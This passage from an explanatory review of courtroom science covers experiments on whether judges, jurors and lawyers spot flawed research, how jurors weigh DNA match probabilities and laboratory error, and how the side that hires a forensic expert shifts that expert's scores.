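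The low admission rates may have another explanation, however. If most judges thought this kind of testimony had no place in a harassment trial, they would exclude even an excellent study, and the experiment would reveal little about whether they could recognize one. But judges were also insensitive to research quality in a later experiment in which they admitted most of the testimony. Jacqueline Austin Chorn (the Austin of the 2013 dissertation) and Kovera published it in 2019, and Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarizes the results. The researchers asked 111 judges about a psychologist who had measured a student's intelligence. The psychologist used a highly reliable test in one version and a less reliable one, with less consistent scores, in another. In a third, the test was reliable but the psychologist expected a particular result.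 None of this affected the judges' rulings or their ratings of the test's scientific quality. With about 37 judges per version, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points in admission rates.

Mock jurors in the 2009 experiment did slightly better. They rated the study with no control group below the sound one, but not the studies with a confound or experimenter bias. None of the flaws changed their verdicts. In an earlier experiment, only jurors who enjoy thinking hard were sensitive to a missing control group.

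The jurors' difficulty with subtle flaws does not seem to come from careless reading. McAuliff and another colleague repeated the test with 223 Californians, using a study of children's memory. Of those who read the version with experimenter bias, 90% recalled that the interviewer had known what results to expect, but they did not treat this as a reason to trust the study less.

These experiments give no sign that judges are more discerning than jurors, but they do not compare the two directly. The jurors rated the quality of the research, while the judges also decided whether a jury could hear it. A judge may think a study is poor and still let the jury weigh it. In *The State of Science in the Courtroom*, Petroff (2025) interviewed seven current and retired federal judges. One said that a judge only has to determine "whether both sides have valid arguments". Another believed that passing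 close questions to the jury meant giving up the gatekeeping role.

Leaving the decision to the jury is riskier if jurors think the judge has already checked the science. Austin cites a 2009 study by Schweitzer and Saks in which people were less critical of scientific evidence when it was presented in a trial than when they saw the same evidence elsewhere. Jurors could then trust a flawed study more because a judge admitted it, even if the judge didn't endorse it.

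The planted-flaw experiments are also limited because nearly all of them use psychological research, which judges may view differently from epidemiology or engineering, and because Kovera worked on most of them. A study with experimenter bias deserves less weight than the same study without it, but its conclusion may still be true. Nobody can say exactly how much less weight it deserves, and a small, reasonable reduction would be hard to detect in a sample of this size.

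### Lawyers as a source of warning

In an adversarial trial, the judge or jury does not have to find a study's flaws alone, because the other side has a strong incentive to point them out if its lawyers or experts recognize them. In 2002, Kovera, McAuliff and Melissa Russano gave employment lawyers the same materials that the Florida judges had read and asked what they would do as opposing counsel.

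Almost all the lawyers (95%) would have asked the judge to exclude the testimony, whether or not the study was sound. Most said they routinely did this with any expert who hurt their case. Only 5% of those who objected mentioned the study's validity, and only half of that 5% identified the flaw. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera adds that the lawyers questioned the validity of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. A judge therefore learns almost nothing about a study's validity from a lawyer's objection.

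The 95 lawyers in the 2019 experiment gave the unreliable intelligence test lower ratings. But they were no more likely to try to exclude it, and Austin reports that they did not write cross-examination questions to expose its unreliability. Some wrote questions about the psychologist's expectations, although those expectations had not affected their ratings. In a real case, a well-funded lawyer would have an expert to find such problems and suggest questions, but a lawyer who could not afford one might never notice them.

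### Opposing experts: discernment or distrust?

The Supreme Court expected opposing evidence to protect jurors from weak science that a judge had let in. An opposing expert could do this by making jurors more discerning, but could also just make them more skeptical of everything. This invented example shows the difference:

| | Jurors who accept a sound study | Jurors who accept a flawed study | Correct responses if half the studies are sound |
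|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Opposing expert makes jurors skeptical | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Opposing expert makes jurors discerning | 70% | 40% | 65% |

Skepticism alone helps only if most of the studies that reach juries are flawed. If 80% were flawed, the skeptical jurors would respond correctly 56% of the time, compared with 38% for jurors who heard no opposing expert. If 80% were sound, skepticism would reduce correct responses from 62% to 44%.

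In 2008, Lora Levett and Kovera used a child sexual abuse case to test whether an opposing expert helps jurors spot flawed research. They varied whether the first expert's study was sound, lacked a control group or had a confound. Some mock jurors heard no opposing expert, some heard one who ignored the first expert's methods, and some heard one who criticized them. Austin reports that an opposing expert moved verdicts toward that expert's side whether or not the first expert's study was sound. Even the expert who criticized the methods did not help jurors recognize either flaw. Kovera recounts that opposing testimony made jurors doubt that other scientists accepted the research, which led them to doubt both experts.

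In a second experiment, published in 2009, an opposing expert who discussed methods helped jurors a little. The case was about sexual harassment, and the flawed study's only flaw was a missing control group. Jurors who heard the criticism rated the sound study as more valid than the flawed one and thought the expert who presented the sound study was more competent, but their verdicts did not change.

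Jurors who rate sound research higher but reach the same verdict may still have used what they had learned, because one study can be a small part of a case. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, an experiment with short written cases, research quality also had no effect on judgments of guilt. The researchers caution against concluding that quality doesn't matter in court, since the cases contained no competing evidence and the research always favored innocence.

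Opposing experts can also cancel out useful testimony. Brian Cutler and Steven Penrod had mock jurors consider an eyewitness who had seen a crime under good or bad conditions. A single expert on memory made jurors pay more attention to those conditions. When a second expert emphasized the limitations of the first expert's research, jurors became more skeptical of the eyewitness but paid less attention to the conditions. In a similar experiment by Jennifer Devenport and Cutler, an opposing expert lowered jurors' opinion of psychology as a science.

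These results are evidence against the economic models' assumption that the adjudicator weighs each disclosed fact correctly. A juror who discounts both experts whenever they disagree will treat a devastating criticism much like a trivial one.

### What has made jurors more discerning

One of the clearer improvements came in a 2015 experiment by Angela Jones and Kovera, in which an opposing expert used a visual demonstration to explain how a study's flaws undermined its conclusion. Jurors who saw the demonstration were better at telling good evidence from bad. It may have worked because it connected each flaw to the conclusion, which jurors do not necessarily do themselves even when they know about a flaw.

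Cross-examination has helped students notice a missing control group, the easiest flaw to spot. Austin and Kovera gave students testimony from an eyewitness expert who had done research with or without a control group. Students who heard an attack on the expert's credentials rated both versions of the research highly, while those who heard a long cross-examination about the research methods rated the version with a control group higher. But in a 1999 experiment, a shorter cross-examination about methods did not help students judge whether the expert's study measured what it was supposed to measure.

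In the second part of their 2019 paper, Chorn and Kovera tested cross-examination on harder flaws, using a videotaped trial and 192 mock jurors. Either a lawyer or the judge questioned the psychologist about the intelligence test. In the version with experimenter bias, she admitted, about as clearly as a real expert is likely to, that her results could be invalid because she had tested only children whom school officials thought might need remedial classes. Jurors still did not rate the test lower than the sound version.

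Cross-examination can also discredit a good expert. In a 1990 experiment by Saul Kassin and colleagues, which Austin describes, a hostile question about a psychologist's credibility made the psychologist less believable to student jurors. This happened even when the psychologist denied the accusation or the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. A lawyer who cannot find a flaw in an expert's research may therefore do just as well by raising an unfounded doubt about the expert's credibility.

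The third safeguard the Supreme Court mentioned was "careful instruction on burden of proof". Such instruction covers how sure jurors need to be, but not how to assess a study. Many jurors do not understand even the burden of proof. In one survey Austin cites, fewer than a third of jurors in criminal cases knew which side had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Rewriting instructions with shorter sentences and more familiar words has improved comprehension.

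As of 2013, Austin knew of no published test of jury instructions about scientific validity. The closest evidence comes from experiments on instructions about eyewitnesses. In a 1996 experiment, jurors who heard the standard American instruction before the evidence became more sensitive to how well the witness could see, while those who heard it afterward only became more skeptical. But in a second experiment by the same researchers, that instruction again produced only skepticism, and a version closer to expert testimony had no effect. The timing may matter, but one positive result is not enough to rely on.

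### Does scientific training help?

Kovera and McAuliff compared Florida judges who had some scientific training with judges who had none. Trained judges rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and the study with a confound lower. This is the best sign in these experiments that technical knowledge helps an adjudicator, since jurors repeatedly missed confounds. But training made no difference to ratings of the studies with no control group or with experimenter bias. The reported benefit was also in judges' ratings of the research. Overall, their decisions to admit it did not depend on its quality.

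The judges had not received their training at random, so the trained ones may already have been better at this kind of reasoning. The same problem affects the forensic science survey. Judges with more training reported excluding more evidence, but Garrett and colleagues found no link between training and how reliable judges thought the various forensic methods were. Training may have made judges stricter without making them more discerning, similar to the effect of opposing experts on jurors. Stricter judges may also seek out more training, or trained judges may remember their exclusions better.

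Ordinary people can learn to reason better about research. Austin cites experiments from 1986 in which training outside the courtroom helped people apply statistical ideas better to everyday problems. Jurors have much less chance to learn during a trial, since each lesson comes from a witness or lawyer who wants a particular verdict.

Judges have more ways to learn the science. Four of the seven whom Petroff interviewed used the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which explains subjects such as statistics and DNA. Several of the seven were advising on its next edition, so they were not typical, and two thought that many other judges did not know about it. Three held tutorials in which experts from both sides spent about half a day teaching the judge the basic science. One of them asked the experts to explain only what they agreed on. Tutorials let a judge learn from the experts before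 deciding which of them is wrong, although Petroff's interviews cannot show whether this leads to better rulings.

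## How jurors and judges understand DNA match probabilities

DNA evidence is a better test of how people weigh evidence than a study with a missing control group, because researchers who know the error rates can calculate how far a match should change someone's mind. They can't calculate exactly how much less convincing a missing control group makes a study. In most experiments, jurors have given a match less weight than the expert's figure implied. But they can give it too much weight when laboratory mistakes are far more common than coincidental matches. Many judges and lawyers also misunderstand match probabilities.

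### From a match to a probability

When a suspect's DNA profile matches one from a crime scene, the expert usually reports the random match probability, which is the chance that an unrelated person's profile would also match. This is not the chance that someone else left the DNA. To work that out, an adjudicator has to combine the match with the other evidence using Bayes' rule, the same calculation as in the earlier example of four facts about a drug:

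odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

For a reported match, the likelihood ratio is its probability if the suspect is the source divided by its probability if someone else is.

Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect left a bloodstain at 1 to 10,000, and the random match probability is 1 in a million. If the laboratory never makes a mistake, the likelihood ratio is 1 million. The odds rise to 1,000,000 to 10,000, or 100 to 1, so the probability that the suspect left the stain is about 99%.

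Suppose the laboratory also reports a false match for 1 in 1,000 people whose profiles differ from the one at the scene, perhaps because someone mixes up two tubes. If *r* is the random match probability and *e* is the rate of false reports, the likelihood ratio is 1/[*r* + *e*(1 − *r*)], or about 1,000. The odds are then about 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. A random match probability of 1 in a trillion would hardly change this, because nearly all the false matches come from laboratory errors.

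The same calculation is easier to follow as counts of people. If 10,001 people are equally likely to have left the stain and the laboratory tests them all, it reports a match for the person who left it and, by mistake, for about 10 others. A suspect who matches is therefore one of about 11 people.

Laboratory error matters much less when the other evidence is strong:

| Odds on the other evidence | Probability after a match, perfect laboratory | Probability after a match, 1 false report in 1,000 |
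|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 99% | 9% |
| 1 to 100 | 99.99% | 91% |
| 1 to 1 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Even a suspect who certainly left the DNA may be innocent, for example if he had visited the house the day before.

### Two opposite mistakes

The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the random match probability as the probability that the suspect is innocent. In the bloodstain case, someone who made this mistake would conclude that there was only a 1 in a million chance that the suspect was not the source. The correct probability is about 1% with a perfect laboratory and 91% with the error-prone one. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) compares this mistake to reasoning that if 99% of Peruvians speak Spanish, 99% of Spanish speakers must be Peruvian. The prosecutor's fallacy is a form of the inverse fallacy, which probably misled many of the magistrate judges in the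 barrel problem.

The defense attorney's fallacy is to dismiss a match because other people would match too. In a country of 300 million, about 300 people would share the profile in the bloodstain case, so a defense lawyer might say that the suspect is just one of 300 and the match proves nothing. But hardly any of those 300 could have been at the scene. Among the 10,000 other people who could have left the stain, the expected number of coincidental matches is 0.01.

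### Two hairs in a sweatshirt

Kaye, Hans and their colleagues tested both fallacies in an unusually realistic experiment. They recruited 480 people who had come to a Delaware courthouse for jury duty, showed them a 70-minute video of a robbery trial and had them deliberate in juries of eight. Two hairs in the robber's discarded sweatshirt matched the defendant's mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers and share with their maternal relatives. The prosecution's expert said that 1 in 5,072 white men would match, or about 6 in the area. The defense expert also counted near matches, which the FBI's rules would not have excluded, and estimated 57 men in the area.

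Kaye and colleagues found that 40% of the jurors committed the defense attorney's fallacy, agreeing that the DNA evidence was worthless because other people could have left the hairs. They estimated that roughly 16% committed the prosecutor's fallacy. Of the jurors who accepted that the test excluded at least 99% of the population, 55% also said there was about a 1% chance that someone else was the robber. But 39% of the jurors who had not accepted the exclusion figure said the same, so many jurors evidently reached 1% some other way. The lawyers may also explain why the defense attorney's fallacy was more common, since the defense lawyer in the video argued it outright, while the prosecutor avoided the prosecutor's fallacy.

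The match was strong evidence even on the defense expert's figures. A juror who trusted the laboratory and thought there was a 10% chance of guilt before hearing about the DNA should have raised that to about 98%. Jurors' average estimate was lower, at 69% before deliberating and 75% afterward. The researchers could not measure how far jurors undervalued the match, because they did not ask what jurors thought of the other evidence. Some jurors reasoned well, including one who pointed out that the defense expert's 57 men would not all be six feet tall with a scar on their face, like the robber.

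The jurors in *Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007) understood the biology fairly well, averaging 5.6 correct answers out of 8 before deliberating and 5.8 afterward. Education made more difference than deliberation did. 90% of jurors worked out that the defendant's half-brother, who had the same father but a different mother, could not be the source of the matching DNA. Jurors had more trouble with the near matches. After deliberating, two-thirds correctly said that these had to be counted, but in the transcripts some jurors accepted the prosecutor's mistaken argument that they were irrelevant.

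None of this shows that jurors could use the match probability correctly. The eight questions were about biology, so a juror could answer all of them correctly and still think the match was worthless.

### Too little weight or too much?

Critics of DNA evidence have worried that a tiny match probability would make jurors forget about laboratory mistakes. A 1995 experiment by Jonathan Koehler and colleagues supports them. According to Kaye and colleagues, mock jurors who heard only that the random match probability was 1 in a billion convicted twice as often as those who also learned about laboratory error.

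Nance and Morris (2005), in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, found nearly the opposite in a large study of people from an Illinois jury pool. The random match probability was 1 in 40,000, and some participants were also told that the laboratory reported false matches 1 time in 1,000. This should have reduced the likelihood ratio from 40,000 to just under 1,000. But where the error rate had any effect, it made jurors more willing to convict. They may have been reassured by the figure because they already suspected the laboratory of making more mistakes than that. In the Delaware study, about a quarter of jurors thought it at least somewhat likely that the hairs were contaminated, although neither side had argued this.

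Nance and Morris concluded, as most earlier researchers had, that jurors tend to undervalue a match. *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?* (Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson, 2013) gave two reasons to doubt this. Many early studies assumed that the laboratory made no mistakes when they calculated how much weight a match deserved, so a juror who sensibly allowed for mistakes would seem to undervalue it. The studies also asked for the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100%, which leaves almost no room to overvalue a match when the correct answer is, say, 99.99%, but plenty of room to undervalue it.

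Thompson and his colleagues ran experiments with students and with people from a county jury pool. Overall, the participants gave the DNA evidence about the right weight. They were less convinced of guilt and less willing to convict when false laboratory reports were more likely. But they gave the match too much weight when false reports were much more likely than coincidental matches.

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, tested a wider range of evidence on 541 Americans recruited online. In their case, a woman had been sexually assaulted at home by a man she could not identify, and the evidence against the suspect was weak. Participants first read that a test of either DNA or a shoeprint from her bathroom was inconclusive, and estimated the chance of guilt. They then read that the test had instead matched the suspect. Fewer than 4% voted to convict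 when the test was inconclusive. After a match, 24% of those who read about DNA voted to convict, compared with 10% of those who read about the shoeprint.

The participants also estimated how likely an innocent man was to be incriminated by coincidence, a laboratory mistake or planted evidence. Thompson and Newman used these estimates to calculate how far each person should have changed their mind. People gave the DNA match about as much weight as their own estimates implied, but they gave the shoeprint much less.

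However, this tests consistency rather than accuracy, so someone who wrongly believes that laboratories never make mistakes can pass. The participants did seem to misunderstand laboratory error. A laboratory is no less likely to mix up two tubes when one holds a rare profile, but participants thought a mistake was less likely when the profile or shoeprint was rarer, even though the expert had said that the figure covered only coincidental matches.

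The participants also responded weakly to differences in the strength of the evidence. When the expert's figures implied a likelihood ratio of 1 million, they changed their estimates about as much as a ratio of 100 would justify. When the figures implied a ratio of 100, they responded as if it were about 10. They therefore gave evidence that was 10,000 times as strong only about 10 times as much weight.

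These numbers come from people who chose from a list running from "impossible" to "certain", on which each step changed the odds about tenfold. Others wrote in the odds themselves, and half of them responded as if the likelihood ratio were 1.5 or less. People may therefore seem to undervalue forensic evidence partly because they are reluctant to write large numbers.

The two readings of these experiments are compatible. Jurors who treat a likelihood ratio of 1 million as if it were 100 give the match too little weight if the laboratory is nearly perfect, but too much if it reports false matches 1 time in 20, because the true ratio is then about 20. Jurors do allow for laboratory error, but they mostly guess at its size, so whether they are too trusting or too skeptical depends on the laboratory's actual error rate.

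### Match probabilities, likelihood ratios and words

Thompson and Newman also varied how the expert described the evidence. Some participants read a random match probability. Others read a likelihood ratio, such as a statement that the evidence was "one million times more likely" if the DNA came from the suspect than if it came from a random person. A third group read only a phrase, such as "very strong support". The phrases came from a British scale on which "very strong" covers likelihood ratios from 10,000 to 1 million.

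Participants then said whether various statements correctly interpreted the expert's testimony. Two of the statements contained the mistake behind the prosecutor's fallacy. At least one of these two was accepted by 86% of those who had read a likelihood ratio, 78% of those who had read a match probability and 26% of those who had read only words. The last figure may overstate the advantage of words, because this group could reject a statement just for containing a number that the expert had never mentioned.

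Across the two types of evidence, people who read the verbal description "very strong support" were no more likely to convict than those who read "moderate support". Larger likelihood ratios did not clearly increase convictions either, and only match probabilities led to clearly more convictions when the evidence was stronger. The finding about likelihood ratios is a problem for software that analyzes mixtures of several people's DNA, because it typically reports likelihood ratios.

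The rates of the prosecutor's fallacy in these studies are hard to compare because agreeing with a plausible statement is much easier than making the mistake unprompted. Only 0.3% of Nance and Morris's participants gave a probability of guilt that exactly matched the fallacy, whereas most of Thompson and Newman's accepted a statement that contained it. However, the statements people accepted were associated with their verdicts. Among people who accepted only the prosecutor's fallacy, 32% voted to convict, compared with 15% of those who accepted neither fallacy and 3% of those who accepted only the defense attorney's fallacy.

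### Judges, lawyers and forensic scientists

Thompson and Newman borrowed their method of testing for fallacies from de Keijser and Elffers, who in 2012 gave Dutch criminal judges and defense lawyers invented forensic reports containing likelihood ratios. The judges and lawyers understood the reports poorly, mostly because of the prosecutor's fallacy. Forensic professionals did much better. This supports the prediction that technical training helps more than courtroom experience, although many of the forensic professionals used likelihood ratios in their work and so had an advantage on this test.

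A later study, *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by criminal justice professionals*, tested how well 269 detectives, crime scene investigators, prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges understood fingerprint reports, some of which used likelihood ratios. They answered about a quarter of the questions incorrectly.

None of these studies gave lay jurors the same test, so they cannot show that judges are no better than jurors. But they show that replacing a jury with a judge would not remove the prosecutor's fallacy from the courtroom.

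### Tutorials and notebooks

Teaching jurors about DNA helps, but less than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests. Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson (2010), in *Improving jury understanding and use of expert DNA evidence*, gave 470 Australians an online murder trial in which most of them watched or heard an 18-minute tutorial from the DNA expert. Those who received the tutorial answered 24% of questions correctly beforehand and 61% afterward. But a group that heard from no DNA expert also improved, from 22% to 38%, perhaps because they were answering the same questions a second time. The tutorial therefore accounted for about 21 of the 37 percentage points gained. Only 3 of the 19 repeated questions came from the part of the tutorial about match probabilities, so most of this improvement was in knowledge of DNA profiling.

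Diagrams and animation seemed to help less knowledgeable jurors. When the expert only spoke, 75% of them convicted, compared with 47% of more knowledgeable jurors. With visual aids, the gap disappeared. Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson consider this an improvement because the other evidence was weak. However, their case had no known correct verdict, and they grouped jurors by what the jurors knew after the trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

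In Delaware, by contrast, jurors with a better understanding of the DNA evidence thought the defendant was more likely to be guilty. Understanding the science better may have corrected opposite mistakes in the two cases. The Australians may have trusted a familiar kind of DNA evidence too much, while the Americans were inclined to dismiss an unfamiliar kind.

The Delaware experiment also tested aids that a court could introduce more cheaply. The National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) reports that some juries could take notes, submit questions, use a checklist about the DNA evidence or consult a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary. None of these groups did significantly better than juries with no aids. When the researchers pooled the groups, jurors with a notebook or checklist did better on some measures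 than jurors without one. Those who used them did better still, but that may be because they were more diligent.

Courts cannot rely on jurors to say when they need help. The Australian participants who found the tutorial easier to follow learned less from it. Thompson and Newman's participants rated their understanding at 6 out of 7 on average, but nearly two-thirds accepted at least one statement of the prosecutor's fallacy.

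### Counting people instead of multiplying probabilities

Expressing the probabilities as numbers of people is the most promising aid for both lay people and professionals. Samuel Lindsey, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested this with law students and legal professionals in 2003. In their example, the random match probability was 1 in a million, and the laboratory reported false matches 1 time in 100,000. Among 10 million men, about 10 would have the profile and about 100 others would get a false match, so only 1 in 11 of the men with a reported match would have the profile. Kaye and colleagues report that people gave more correct answers when given expected numbers of true and false matches like these.

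Expressing a match probability as a number of people can also encourage the defense attorney's fallacy if the expert counts the wrong people. Jurors who hear that 300 people in the country share a profile may think all 300 are equally likely suspects. The expert has to count only people who could have committed the crime, and include false reports of a match as well as coincidental matches.

An expert usually cannot say how many people that is, because it depends on the rest of the evidence. Kaye and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could show jurors what a match would mean for a range of starting probabilities, as the table for the bloodstain case does. A juror or judge could then choose the row that fits their view of the other evidence, without doing the multiplication.

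## How the side that hires an expert shifts the expert's opinion

Many expert opinions leave more room for judgment than a random match probability, which is the same whichever side asks for it. Psychologists and psychiatrists who assess how dangerous an offender is tend to give higher scores when they work for the prosecution than for the defense, even if they read identical files. Lawyers widen the gap by calling experts who already agree with them. Courts have several remedies, but most address only one of these two causes.

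### Slanting, drift and selection

An expert's testimony can favor the paying side because the expert slants it deliberately. A sincere expert can also drift toward the client's view after taking the job, which psychologists call adversarial allegiance. Or the lawyer may have hired the expert because the expert already held that view.

In a single case, it is hard to tell whether a lawyer selected an expert who already held a favorable view, the expert deliberately slanted the report, or the expert's opinion sincerely shifted toward the hiring side. The forensic psychologist Karen Franklin's *Adversarial allegiance* (2015) describes two examiners who recommended confining a man as a sexual predator and changed their minds three years later, after they had switched from the government's side to the defense. The timing makes selection an unlikely explanation, but it does not show whether they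 slanted their reports or sincerely came to see the case differently. Penalties for dishonesty might stop deliberate slanting, but they would not affect experts whose opinions had sincerely shifted or whom lawyers had chosen for views they already held.

### One expert out of ten

Selection alone can make honest experts look like partisans. Suppose that experts' estimates of a drug's risk follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the true value. The plaintiff's lawyer consults ten experts and calls the one with the highest estimate, and the manufacturer's lawyer consults ten others and calls the one with the lowest. On average, the highest of ten estimates is 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, and the lowest is 1.54 below it. The two witnesses differ by about three standard deviations on average, even though none of the 20 experts is biased.

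The next table shows the results when the adjudicator takes the midpoint between the two witnesses' opinions. Figures are in standard deviations, and the typical error is the root mean square error.

| Experts consulted (family, maker) | Average gap between the witnesses | Average bias of the midpoint | Typical error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2 and 2 | 1.13 | 0 | 0.58 |
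| 10 and 10 | 3.08 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 10 and 1 | 1.54 | 0.77 toward the family | 0.96 |

A single neutral expert would have a typical error of 1, so the midpoint between two carefully selected partisans is much more accurate. Each witness gave the most extreme estimate in a group of ten, so the pair carries some information about all 20. As with the crates in Froeb and Kobayashi's model, the effects of selection on the two sides cancel out, but only if both sides search equally hard, the experts' estimates are centered on the truth, and the question has a numerical answer. If only one side can afford to consult several experts, the midpoint moves toward that side.

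Some experts also choose which sides they will work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whose requests they would accept in a capital case. Of these, 68% would work for whichever of the prosecution, defense or court asked, and 20% would refuse all three. Another 9% would work for the defense alone or for the defense and the court, but not for the prosecution. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. Those who refused only the prosecution opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone, so the two sides were choosing from different pools of experts before either side contacted one.

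### Opposing evaluators in real hearings

Some American states can confine sexual offenders after their prison sentences if a court finds them likely to offend again. These hearings are useful to researchers because experts on opposite sides often score the same man with the same tools. One is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), on which evaluators rate traits such as glibness and superficial charm. The maximum score is 40, and a score of 30 or more conventionally indicates psychopathy. Another is the Static-99, later revised as the Static-99R, which relies mostly on countable facts such as age and earlier convictions.

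In a 2008 study of 23 Texas cases, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues found that prosecution experts gave higher scores on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) than defense experts. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports the effect size as *d* = 1.03, meaning the two sides' average scores were about one standard deviation apart.

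*Rater (dis)agreement on risk assessment measures in sexually violent predator proceedings* (Meeks, Turner and colleagues, 2009), a larger study by the same group, measured how well opposing evaluators agreed. It used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters always give the same score and about 0 when their scores are unrelated. *Reliability of Risk Assessment Measures Used in Sexually Violent Predator Proceedings* (2012) gives a baseline from evaluations for Florida's commitment program.

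| Tool | Opposing evaluators | Florida evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Static-99 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Minnesota Sex Offender Screening Tool–Revised | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| PCL-R | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Opposing evaluators agreed less on every tool, and their differences often favored the side that had hired them. But even the Florida evaluators agreed only moderately on the PCL-R, so partisanship cannot be the whole problem. Franklin's *New evidence of psychopathy test's poor accuracy in court* (2014) reports that David DeMatteo and colleagues (2013) found the same in 29 cases from around the country. Prosecution experts scored offenders about five points higher than defense experts did. They gave almost half of the offenders 30 or more, while defense experts gave less than 10% a score that high. Yet experts on the same side agreed even less than opposing experts did.

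Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (*When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, 2012) had two independent raters rescore 44 of the disputed Texas offenders from their files. The raters agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.95), but little with the state's experts (0.29) or the defense's (0.14). They also gave higher scores than the experts did, so the correct scores may not have been halfway between the two sides'. However, the raters had only files, while the original experts may have interviewed the men. In 44 comparison cases without a defense score, the raters agreed better with the state's experts (0.63). The defense may therefore have sought a second opinion mainly on men who were hard to score.

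Lawyers may choose experts whose attitudes already favor their side, or experts may come to favor that side after a lawyer hires them (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014, *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*). None of these field studies can separate the two effects, because only an experiment that assigns experts to sides at random can do that.

### The 2013 experiment

For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders and deceived them about who was paying. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered free training in the PCL-R and the Static-99R to practitioners who would return three weeks later to score files for an out-of-state "justice system" at $100 per file. Each participant then met for 15 minutes with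 a real lawyer, who claimed to work for the prosecution in half of the meetings and for the defense in the other half.

The lawyer made a mild pitch in both roles. In the defense role, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending. In the prosecution role, he said that the offenders his office brought to trial were a select, more dangerous group. He hinted at future work in both cases, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). Four participants recognized the deception, and the researchers discarded their data. The rest scored up to four real case files with the names removed, including one for a man with very few psychopathic traits.

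On the three main cases, experts who believed they were working for the prosecution scored offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R than those who believed they were working for the defense. Short gives effects of *d* = 0.55 to 0.85 for the PCL-R and 0.14 to 0.42 for the Static-99R. The Static-99R difference was statistically significant in at most one case. If scores are roughly normal, an effect of 0.85 means that a random prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a random defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the hiring side made no difference.

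The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of allegiance, because the 3% figure is based on research settings, where raters agree unusually well. In this study, even experts on the same side disagreed widely. In one case, prosecution experts' scores ranged from about 12 to 35 and defense experts' from about 17 to 34. A three-point difference in averages and an effect size of 0.7 imply a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. With that much spread and no allegiance, the prosecution expert would still score more than six points higher in about 16% of pairs, so allegiance roughly doubled the number of such gaps.

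This experiment is still the best evidence that hiring changes experts' opinions, because random assignment rules out the possibility that lawyers chose experts who already agreed with them. The effect may be stronger in real cases, where experts can spend months with the lawyers and gather their own information. But it may also be weaker, because the participants only scored files, and an expert who expects a hostile cross-examination might be more careful.

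### Why some opinions move more than others

PCL-R scores probably shifted more than Static-99R scores because the PCL-R gives the expert more decisions to make. Each of its 20 items is scored 0, 1 or 2, so an expert who scores three doubtful items one point higher adds three points to the total without making an obvious mistake. Experts scoring the Static-99R can still disagree about what a record means, but they have less room to disagree about items such as the offender's age.

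A more objective score does not guarantee an objective opinion, because experts can present the same Static-99R score next to reoffending rates for either ordinary offenders or a high-risk group. When Caroline Chevalier and colleagues surveyed 109 evaluators, those who usually worked for the defense preferred to report scores in ways that made the risk look as low as possible, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*. Franklin adds that prosecution experts were far more likely to use the high-risk comparison.

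Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter (2016) tested whether the quality of the evidence matters. They asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl who had allegedly suffered sexual abuse. The request came from either the prosecution or the defense, and the interview was either fairly sound or highly suggestive. Experts planned testimony that favored the side that had asked them, but only when the interview was fairly sound. When it was badly flawed, both groups concentrated on its flaws. (Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarizes the study under a title that nearly reverses this result.)

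Being hired by one side did not significantly change the experts' ratings of the girl's accuracy or the quality of the interview. They seem to have seen much the same evidence but chosen different parts of it to discuss. This selectiveness is less worrying than a biased conclusion if both sides call an expert, since each expert can supply what the other left out, but more worrying if only one side can afford an expert.

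Psychologists have explained allegiance by loyalty to a team, the habit of looking for evidence that confirms what one expects, and the hope of further work. The 2013 experiment included all three, so it cannot separate their effects. The experts' own views were little help, since those in public jobs thought private practitioners would be more susceptible to allegiance, and older experts thought younger ones would be.

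### Later tests

Attempts to reproduce allegiance in the laboratory have had mixed results. In Short's first experiment, 82 participants read a police interrogation, and some also received material from the prosecution or the defense. Those who did moved toward that side in their views of the suspect's guilt and of how coercive the questioning was. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) report in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* that Sauerland and colleagues produced allegiance with letters from opposing sides, but Arbiyah and colleagues used the same letters and did not.

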